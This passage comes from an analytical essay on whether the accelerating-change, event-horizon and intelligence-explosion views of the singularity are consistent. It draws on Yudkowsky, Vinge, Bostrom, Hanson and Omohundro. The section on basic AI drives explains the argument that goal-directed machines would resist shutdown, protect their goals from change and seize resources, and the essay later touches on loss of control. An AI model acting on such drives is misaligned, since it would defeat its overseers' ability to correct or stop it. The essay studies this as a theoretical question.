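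But ratings come from past results, and a new kind of mind has none. Anyone forecasting that a superintelligence will get its way has to estimate its lead without a rating. The table also applies only to chess, where everyone knows what counts as winning.

### A random player with the same odds

In several blog posts in October 2008, Yudkowsky returned to Deep Blue's kind of unpredictability. In one of them, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he describes playing against a much better opponent. He can't predict the opponent's next move, but the more it surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose.

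He then imagines writing down the odds he would give each of Kasparov's possible moves and building a machine that picks moves at random according to those odds. He would give any single move the same odds whether Kasparov or the machine were playing, but the machine is a far worse player. It will occasionally open by moving the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares, which Yudkowsky calls a dreadful move.

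Small errors in the odds can make the machine lose. Suppose that in every position Yudkowsky gives a 2 percent chance to moves that would lose the game, because he isn't good enough to see what is wrong with them. Kasparov would see the problem each time, but in a 40-move game the machine has a 55 percent chance of playing at least one of these moves.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same comparison between Deep Blue and a "RandomBlue". An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, who should assume the move is strong, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A list of odds for each move leaves out the most useful thing the observer knows, which is that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

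One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, but the result is again easy to predict, because the random player loses. An observer therefore can't infer who will win from a player's unpredictability alone. The observer also needs to know what the player is trying to do and how good the player is at it.

### What a forecaster has to know

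Yudkowsky's next example, in *Belief in Intelligence*, is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He has no idea which way his friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets.

A commenter thought Yudkowsky was making this sound too mysterious. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows what the temperature will be next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter is right that this is ordinary behavior for any system that corrects its course towards a target. The example also shows that the forecast has little to do with intelligence, since a thermostat has almost none. Its owner can predict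 the temperature because they know the target and that the heating is powerful enough.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of being less sure about a mind's actions and more sure about their results. The article explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on AI, so the person who put the strong event horizon claim into words in 2007 has also supplied the best reply to it. (He had listed it as Vinge's view and never said that he shared it.)

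The most formal version of the Deep Blue argument also stops at the third step. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. His claim doesn't rule out predicting what those actions will achieve.

Forecasting an intelligence explosion is more like predicting that a friend will reach the airport than predicting which turns the friend will take. The forecast doesn't specify how the machine will improve itself, so the argument from Deep Blue doesn't count against it. But it still needs support of its own. However much the friend wants to reach the airport, a closed bridge will prevent it if there is no other route. Similarly, a machine's attempts to become smarter won't cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement triggers less than one more of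 the same size. Whether it does depends on the problem of building minds, so knowing the machine's goals doesn't help settle the question.

### The objections of 1998

Bostrom and Hanson had attacked the strong claim ten years before these posts, in the discussion Hanson organized around Vinge's idea. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the aftermath, nobody can tell which present actions would make it better or worse, so there is no reason to try to make it go well.

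Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space as a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction assumes that the machine wants more matter or energy, but physics alone sets an upper limit on its growth. Because nothing travels faster than light, the amount of matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of the time since the expansion began, if matter is spread fairly evenly. The machine's supply of matter therefore cannot keep doubling at a steady pace, however intelligent it is. At the maximum rate, the amount reached in the first 100 years would double after another 26 years, while the amount reached in the first 1,000 years would take another 260 years to double.

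This forecast contradicts Vinge's suggestion that people have found no sign of alien civilizations because those civilizations have become too strange to interact with, since a sphere that swallows stars ought to be noticeable. In his reply to the novelist David Brin, Vinge agreed that self-destruction would explain the lack of signs better than a singularity would. The lack of signs is a slight problem for Bostrom too, because if superintelligences usually expand, astronomers might have expected to see one by now. He can answer that civilizations are very rare, or that none has reached that stage.

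He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economics would predict some of their behavior. For instance, none should trade ten units of energy for something a rival offers for five. But he suspected there would be only one superintelligence.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal is to predict the future from the values of a superintelligence's makers. A superintelligence would have great power to arrange the world as it wanted, so a forecaster who knew its values would know roughly where the world was heading. Bostrom thought that only a few sets of values were plausible, because they would be those of the most influential people at the time. He compared the possible futures to tracks, each leading to the arrangement of matter that best satisfies one set of values. A forecaster could predict roughly where a track ends without knowing the steps along it.

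Bostrom admitted that such knowledge might be very abstract. A forecaster could know that the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible without knowing what physical arrangement would produce it, or what it would be like to live there. Bostrom accepted that people might be unable to understand the aftermath in this sense, but denied that this would prevent useful predictions about it.

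The proposal depends on machines having the values their makers intended. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could in principle want to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. He expected unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. Vinge had been less confident in 1993. He thought any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous machines. If he was right, the makers' stated values are a poor guide to what their machines will do.

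### Can people understand a higher mind in outline?

Hanson objected to the comparison with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, not because it is lower on a single scale of intelligence. Human language can express almost any idea, and even quite stupid computer programs can take in most things if someone explains them in enough detail. Groups can also manage what no individual can, as they already do with systems too complex for any one person to understand.

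*Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 message to the Extropians' email list, argues that the sciences of mind already let people imagine a "zoo of possible minds", with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and work out when somebody would want to build them. This would be futile only if human minds could never grasp the most important concepts. Researchers have found no concepts that are beyond human minds, but that is weak evidence that none exist, since people would not notice a concept they could not grasp.

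Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the open discussion, argued that even an insect can predict something about people. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it treats any large animal as a possible threat and flies away. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, its simple model of them works. By the same reasoning, people might get a few things right about a superhuman mind even if they are far less intelligent than it is.

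Hanson's argument is good evidence that people could follow a superhuman mind's explanation of at least some of what it was doing. It is less useful for forecasting, because nobody can ask for the explanation before the mind exists. Finney's argument is better for forecasting, although a butterfly's success is very modest.

Vinge largely accepted Hanson's other complaint, that the word "unknowable" had stopped intelligent people from thinking about the subject. Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used the word to silence others. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow enough for people to influence it, such speculation was "a matter of life and death".

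In the same replies, Vinge gave opinions about what superhuman minds could and couldn't do. He recalled once suggesting that after the singularity, any goal a human could state might be attainable, as long as people could measure success objectively. This forecast has the same form as Yudkowsky's later examples. But Vinge thought the physicist Michael Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could reach, and he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

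### Drives that many goals share

All of these forecasts are easier if one knows the machine's goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that some of them don't require it. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would help it win, but it couldn't win any games if somebody switched it off, and it would win fewer if somebody changed its goal. Unless its designers take precautions, it will therefore try to get more resources, avoid being switched off and protect its goal from changes. A machine with the goal of proving theorems or making park benches would have the same reasons to do these things.

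Omohundro's list also includes self-improvement, which is useful for many different goals. If a machine has a year to make as much of something as it can and spends the first month doubling its speed, it has 11 months left at twice the pace. It therefore produces 22 months' worth of output instead of 12. Whether it makes theorems or benches, doubling its speed increases its total output as long as the doubling takes less than half of the available time.

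Omohundro's argument resolves Chalmers's worry about motivation, since it implies that a wide range of machines would have a reason to improve themselves. It also supports Bostrom's prediction of a growing sphere, since many goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy.

Arbital adds an example of outsiders recognizing these common aims. Explorers who found a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could work out that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently. They could conclude that something very intelligent had designed it without knowing what it was for.

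The argument has exceptions. A machine that has to fetch one cup of coffee gains nothing by spending a month on its own design, and designers could build a machine that avoids changing itself. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them, and nobody knows how often something will. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined his paper as one of five famous predictions about AI. They concluded from the five cases, among other things, that experts tend to be overconfident and that predictions need greater uncertainty. Even so, there is a clear argument for the forecast that most ambitious machines will seek more resources in the aftermath, and the comparison with Deep Blue gives no reason to reject it.

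### When a machine designs its successor

A self-improving machine also faces the event horizon. According to Arbital, a mind that builds a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves either, but they understood how it chose them and knew that it would try to win.

The argument for the strong event horizon claim applies to any two minds of unequal intelligence. If the claim is true, a superhuman machine could not predict anything about a successor smarter than itself, including whether the successor would share its goals. A machine that cared about those goals would then have a good reason not to build a smarter successor. The loop might stop after a single step, even if further improvements were technically easy.

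The strong claims therefore conflict in a second way, which doesn't involve human forecasters. An explosion driven by careful machines requires each of them to predict something about a mind smarter than itself. But a machine that feared its rivals might be less careful and build a successor it couldn't predict, and natural selection produced human brains without foreseeing anything. The strong event horizon claim, if true, would make an explosion less likely but wouldn't rule one out.

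### What the horizon still hides

The aftermath is not absolutely unpredictable, but much of Vinge's view still holds, partly because forecasters may not know an AI's goal. In his five-minute talk from 2007, Yudkowsky describes all human minds as one small dot in the space of possible minds, with AI as everything outside it. He says that asking what "an AI" will do makes no sense, because the answer depends on which AI. From Omohundro's drives, a forecaster can predict that many of these minds will collect resources, but not what they will do with them. An observer could try to infer the goal from what a mind has already achieved, as Arbital suggests, but in a fast transition there may be little time to watch.

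A superhuman mind may also use facts that nobody else has discovered. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they wouldn't recognize the sketch as a solution because they don't know the physics that makes it work. Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, since even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. The real world has far more undiscovered facts than tic-tac-toe does.

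Another message from July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*, describes Vinge's worry that although people have always been wrong about how things will turn out, beyond the horizon they would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about surprises quantified this difference by measuring the surprise of an event as −log₂ p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave it. The surprise is 1 bit for a coin toss, about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand event, and infinite for an event given zero probability. In practice, a careful forecaster can avoid infinite surprise by setting aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but this doesn't help anybody prepare.

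A mathematical result from July 2026 is an example of a discovery that was hard to foresee. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and a second map of the same kind, which turns (u, v) into (u − v², v), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that such a reverse map exists whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero.

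The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that a nonzero determinant guarantees only that a map can be undone in a small region around each point. The title of a post by Cook (2026), *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, sums up why the conjecture fails. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a map in three variables that meets this condition but has no inverse. He announced the result in a casual social media post, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

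Mathematicians had failed to find such a map for 87 years, but checking it took very little time, since that only requires computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same point. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does this with a short piece of code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement. Explaining the map was harder. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, could explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but not their coefficients.

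This example supports part of the case for a horizon. Someone who knew the goal and the model's abilities still couldn't have predicted success, because if the conjecture had been true, no mind, however intelligent, could have found a counterexample. The result depended on a mathematical fact that nobody knew. The explosion depends on how hard it is to improve a mind, which is also unknown.

However, people easily recognized the answer once they saw it, so their position was closer to Mark Twain's in the modern world than to a goldfish's. People in the eleventh century could likewise have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air. Many questions about the aftermath can't be tested so quickly. The discovery is also limited evidence about minds far above ours, since human mathematicians posed the question and worked with the model.

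The last part of the case for a horizon is that the predictable results may not be the ones that matter most. "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of final positions, and a chess player has no reason to care which one occurs. But a prediction that a driver will reach the airport on time leaves out whether he will run anybody over on the way, which his passenger does care about. Similarly, a superintelligence might reach its goal as predicted, while everything people cared about depended on the side effects.

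Unlikely outcomes can matter more than likely ones when more is at stake in them. Suppose a forecaster is 99 percent sure of the general course of events, and the remaining 1 percent consists of outcomes with a thousand times as much at stake. About 91 percent of the expected stakes then lie in the outcomes the forecast leaves out. Finney's butterfly, for example, is right to avoid large animals, but its model of people could not prepare it for insecticide.

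The claim that we can't predict a smarter mind's methods, side effects or unknown goals is compatible with an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky believes roughly this combination, and Vinge's milder claim is just as compatible with an explosion. The two schools contradict each other only if the event horizon school claims that nothing about the aftermath is predictable, and the comparison with Deep Blue doesn't support that.

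## Which combinations of the claims are consistent?

Whether the strong claims contradict one another depends on their scope. A claim can apply to every date or only to the years up to the threshold. It can also concern the rate of progress, its outcome, or the detailed conduct of smarter minds, such as what they invent and how they use it. Narrowing the dates or subject of a claim makes it easier to combine with the others but less informative.

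| School | Unrestricted strong claim | Restricted strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | The curves that fit past technology continue at every date, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive, both before and after the threshold. | The curves continue up to the threshold, and forecasters can use them to date it with fair precision. |
| Event horizon | Nobody before the threshold can have good grounds for any forecast about the aftermath. | Nobody before the threshold can predict the detailed conduct of smarter minds, though people may be able to predict outcomes and rough rates. |
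| Intelligence explosion | Self-improvement runs away to superintelligence, and all technology advances at a pace far above the old human one. | Self-improvement runs away to superintelligence, but factories, governments and daily life may change much more slowly. |

Yudkowsky's essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog is worded more like the unrestricted readings. He sets no end date for the curves, calls the future "absolutely unpredictable" and applies the faster pace to technological progress in general. People who defend these ideas often mean something more limited, as Vinge did in 1998. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), even a rapid explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to transform daily life, because firms must reorganize their work and people must decide when to trust the machines.

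### The combinations

The next table covers only cases where somebody eventually builds a smarter-than-human mind. Without one, there is no aftermath to predict, and the strong intelligence explosion claim is false.

| Claims | Unrestricted readings | Restricted readings | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core claims | Consistent | No restriction needed | None of them includes precise dates, a ban on all prediction or a guarantee of superintelligence. |
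| Accelerating change and event horizon | Inconsistent | Consistent | Good forecasts for the aftermath can't exist if nobody can make any, but curves that end at the threshold offer none. |
| Accelerating change and intelligence explosion | Inconsistent | Consistent | The explosion leaves the old curve only after the restricted forecasts have ended. |
| Event horizon and intelligence explosion | Consistent, but nobody could have good grounds for expecting the explosion | Consistent | Reaching superintelligence is an outcome, and people can sometimes predict an outcome without the steps. |
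| All three strong claims | Inconsistent | Consistent | Two of the unrestricted pairs already fail, while one imagined world can satisfy all the restricted claims. |

If the claim about the curves applies only up to the threshold, both outright contradictions disappear, even with the other two claims at full strength. People can also have good grounds for expecting an explosion if the event horizon claim covers only detailed conduct.

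Restricting the intelligence explosion to AI, however, does not remove the contradiction. Even if only AI's abilities depart from their earlier trend, that contradicts any forecast that extended the trend.

The intelligence explosion school can therefore keep its whole claim, while the other two schools give up part of theirs. Yudkowsky belongs to that school and worded all six claims, so this result might reflect his wording. But it fits fairly well with what Kurzweil and Vinge wrote themselves. Kurzweil published dated forecasts for the aftermath, so he would have to give up part of his position. Vinge had already retreated to something close to the restricted event horizon claim when he answered his critics.

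Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion conflict, with one exception. If past technology already followed a hyperbolic curve, like the one Roodman fitted to world output, extending that curve past the threshold would give an explosion, and both unrestricted claims could be true. However, machines would have to speed up research by exactly the amount needed to stay on that curve, and nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

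### Do the core claims support each other?

The three core claims support each other, in the sense that learning any one is true gives us a reason to become more confident in the other two. Some of these links are much stronger than others.

The strongest link is between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The core claim of the intelligence explosion applies only if technology can produce smarter-than-human minds, and the core claim of the event horizon includes the forecast that it soon will. Together, but not separately, the two claims imply that a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones will soon begin. The intelligence explosion also supports the event horizon, because such a loop would produce minds even further beyond ours and make the future stranger.

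Accelerating change gives weaker support to the other two claims. It suggests smarter minds will arrive sooner, but not that they will make the future different in kind. It is also weak evidence for a feedback loop in intelligence, because past acceleration came from better tools and more people, while brains stayed much the same. Sandberg thinks historical growth data can probably neither support nor undermine models of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

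The other two core claims partly support the core claim of accelerating change, because both suggest that the coming decades will bring more change than the last few did. They have no bearing on whether technology changed faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago, which is also part of that claim.

Each core claim could also be true while another is false. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom considered a world with advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because people would still need years to design the complicated things they wanted to build. Technology in this world would speed up without smarter-than-human minds, at least until the design problems became too hard.

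Sandberg describes the reverse case, a "linear takeover", which he bases on a sketch by Yudkowsky. Suppose nearly all humans score between 90 and 110 on some scale of intelligence, and machines start at zero and gain two points a year. The machines spend 45 years below the human range, pass through it in ten years and keep rising at the same pace. People may think progress has suddenly exploded, because they barely notice differences between machines much less intelligent than themselves. The world still ends up with machines far more intelligent than humans, so the core claim of the event horizon school can be true while that of the accelerating change school is false.

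A feedback loop could also exist without making the future very strange if, for example, it turned a first gain of 5 percent into about 10 percent and then stopped. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops whose gains soon fizzle out. A world of slightly smarter people would satisfy the core claim of the intelligence explosion, but few would call it different in kind from today's.

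Because the claims support one another, all three are more likely to be true together than if they were independent. Suppose someone gives each core claim a 50 percent chance. If the claims were independent, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. Mutual support could raise this to at most 50 percent. A story that includes acceleration, strange new minds and a feedback loop cannot be more probable than a story with only one of them, though it may be more persuasive.

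### A world in which all three restricted claims hold

Describing one possible world, however unlikely, in which all the claims in a set are true proves that the set is consistent.

Suppose that the ability of AI has doubled every year for decades while people did the research. At the start of 2030, it is about a thousandth of the level at which machines surpass people. Forecasters extend the trend by ten doublings and predict that AI will reach that level in 2040. They may be wrong about the level, but even a fourfold error would move the date by only two years. In this example the forecast is correct, and AI reaches the level at the start of 2040.

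Machines then take over the research. Their first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If this continued forever, the total time would be:

12 + 8.4 + 5.9 + … = 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months

Ability would then be infinite, but a physical limit stops the process after ten doublings, or about 39 months.

| Time | Ability (threshold = 1) | Time to the next doubling | Ability on the old curve |
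|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years before the threshold | 0.001 | 12 months | 0.001 |
| Threshold | 1 | 12 months | 1 |
| 12 months after | 2 | 8.4 months | 2 |
| 33 months after | 32 | 2 months | 7 |
| 39 months after | 1,024 | None, because of the physical limit | 9 |

The restricted claim of accelerating change is true in this world, because the old curve gave a good date for the threshold. The explosion also occurs, since ability rises about a thousandfold and ends at more than 100 times the old curve's value. The restricted event horizon claim holds if nobody in 2030 could have predicted what the machines would invent or how they would use their inventions.

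Forecasters in 2030 might still have predicted the outcome without knowing the rate. Suppose they had good reason to believe that each doubling would take between 0.6 and 0.9 times as long as the last. Ten doublings would then take between 30 and 78 months, so they could be confident of a thousandfold rise within seven years of the threshold. But the record of steady yearly doublings could not have justified that belief. If each doubling had taken 1.1 times as long as the last, the same rise would have taken almost 16 years.

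In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model with a similar structure, which Sandberg summarizes. The model starts when machines have nearly reached human ability. Spending on AI adds machine researchers to a fixed number of human computer scientists, and the larger the combined community, the faster the price of computing falls. At the start, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years.

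The formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years if the first year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research ability as the whole human community has. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years. The model therefore begins with a steady trend and ends in an explosion. It covers only computer science, so it fits the restricted explosion claim best.

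### What Vinge and Bostrom did with the three ideas

Vinge used all three ideas in 1993, mostly consistently. He needed the hardware trend only to date the threshold. He also listed signs that should appear before it, such as automation taking over higher-level jobs and radical ideas spreading faster. He thought new ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He expected that after the threshold, developments once thought to be a million years away would arrive within a century. That is a forecast of the rate of progress, so it contradicts the unrestricted event horizon claim but is compatible with the restricted one.

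Joining the ideas made it less clear what a singularity was. Vinge calls superhumanity the "essence" of the singularity in one place in his essay, and gives an "intellectual runaway" the same role in another. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines become superhuman without any runaway, and it is unclear from Vinge's essay whether that would count as a singularity.

Vinge's answer was clearer by September 1998, when he reduced his position to two claims that do not mention a runaway. In the same message, he listed a soft takeoff, a hard takeoff and no singularity at all as possibilities. In his replies to the commentators, he treated extremely fast progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

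One of those commentators was Bostrom, who had divided the singularity into three claims in the discussion that Hanson organized:

- Verticality: at some point technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody creates a machine with superhuman intelligence.
- Unpredictability: beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom couldn't tell which of the three claims were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity, though he thought Vinge believed them all. If the first two came true and people could still predict the aftermath, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or Vinge had been wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom considered this a question about words, but thought people had to settle it to avoid misunderstanding each other. He doubted only the claim of unpredictability, and separating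 the claims let him reject it while keeping the other two.

Prediction can also fail without superintelligence. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which the price and quantity of a product keep adjusting to each other. With some supply and demand curves, the market becomes chaotic and small errors grow exponentially, which creates a prediction horizon. If an error of 1 percent doubled every month, for example, it would pass 100 percent in the seventh month.

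Bostrom's division also has a drawback, because it leaves out the cause of the change. Very fast progress and superintelligence could both come from an enormous rise in human spending, with little self-improvement. Verticality also specifies no curve or date, so it avoids contradicting the event horizon claim only by giving up the forecasts that make accelerating change useful.

### A formula that hides the disagreement

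Unlike Bostrom, who divided the singularity, Eden (2016) combined acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence into a single formula in *The Singularity Controversy*. The formula is consistent, but mainly because its terms are so broad.

"Acceleration" can refer to the growth of intelligence, of computing per dollar, of economic output or of the energy that flows through a given mass, so Good's intelligence explosion counts as an example. "Discontinuity" can mean a change that takes a few hours or one that takes decades. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both fit the formula, yet they disagree about how fast computing will improve once machines do the research, so the formula doesn't help decide between them.

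Writers also use "discontinuity" in different senses. Eden means a limit on what people can understand or foresee. Thorstad, whose version of the hypothesis draws on earlier work by Eden and colleagues, means a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. People could clearly foresee that loss of control, so evidence for a discontinuity in Thorstad's sense need not be evidence for one in Eden's.

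According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson agrees with only part of the formula. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to consider it more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity, such as the emergence of life. His position is coherent, so even the core claim of the event horizon does not follow from the other two components.

### Defending the explosion alone

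By contrast, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, defended the intelligence explosion in their 2012 essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* without assuming that Moore's Law would continue, that technology would follow exponential curves or even that AI progress would speed up. They argued that many routes could lead to human-level AI and then to an explosion. A ten-year stall in chip progress would therefore invalidate Kurzweil's dates but not their argument.

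This made their forecast less precise. They thought there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, which doesn't much help a government decide what to do in the next five years. They also could not use a long record of smooth growth as evidence, so they had to argue directly that machines would get large returns from using their intelligence to improve themselves.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a similarly narrow claim, that feedback loops could overcome the rising difficulty of further progress if AI automates AI research. The claim doesn't cover when that automation would happen or what the resulting minds would do. Evidence about research returns can therefore count for or against it, regardless of whether Kurzweil's curves continue or Vinge's horizon exists.

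### Past the event horizon on a smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the vocabulary of all three schools. He opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He describes AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and calls technological progress "one smooth curve".

Altman can't mean an event horizon in Yudkowsky's sense, since he goes on to make forecasts. He expected systems that could figure out novel insights in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first forecast was right, as Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. He also predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and that in the most important ways the decade might not be wildly different. This is in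 tension with even the core claim of the event horizon, although he adds that the 2030s will probably be very different from any earlier time in other ways.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reads the event horizon as a point of no return, which AI passes when it can improve itself without people. This interpretation is better and fits the physics, because nothing that crosses the edge of a black hole can come back, while physicists can predict what happens to an object as it crosses, as a commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out. Read this way, Altman's opening sentence doesn't conflict with any of his forecasts, but it becomes a claim about self-improvement rather than the limits of prediction.

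Klainerman doubts that AI has passed this point. He accepts that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. For instance, AlphaEvolve has proposed better versions of algorithms used to train its own language model. He compares this partial self-improvement to attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals, in which scientists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a few working parts as a complete loop, but it isn't an objection to the core claim of the intelligence explosion, which requires only some positive feedback. Altman's "larval" version also counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work.

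Altman's smooth curve is harder to combine with the rest of his essay. He writes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is a property of exponential growth. If ability doubles every year, the next ten years always bring about 1,000 times as much growth as the last ten. But he also says AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. A decade of research in a month is 120 times the old speed, which could shorten a doubling time of a year to about three days if nothing else held it back. The curve could still be smooth, with no jumps, but people could not rely on its past doubling time to predict its future growth.

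A smooth curve would not guarantee safety either. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine. That is a little harsh, since he acknowledges that making AI pursue what people really want is still an unsolved problem. But the reply is right that a steady rise in ability is no reassurance. People's safety depends on what the machines do with their ability, which the curve does not measure and which remains hidden under the restricted event horizon claim.

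By August 2026, Axios was quoting Altman and Elon Musk as saying the world was already in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed the world in its "foothills". Musk reasoned that AI was already superhuman at many things. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and added that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. A superhuman proof is good evidence for a singularity in Musk's sense, but METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is better evidence for one in Axios's sense. Klainerman's point of no return would require AI to keep improving without human involvement.
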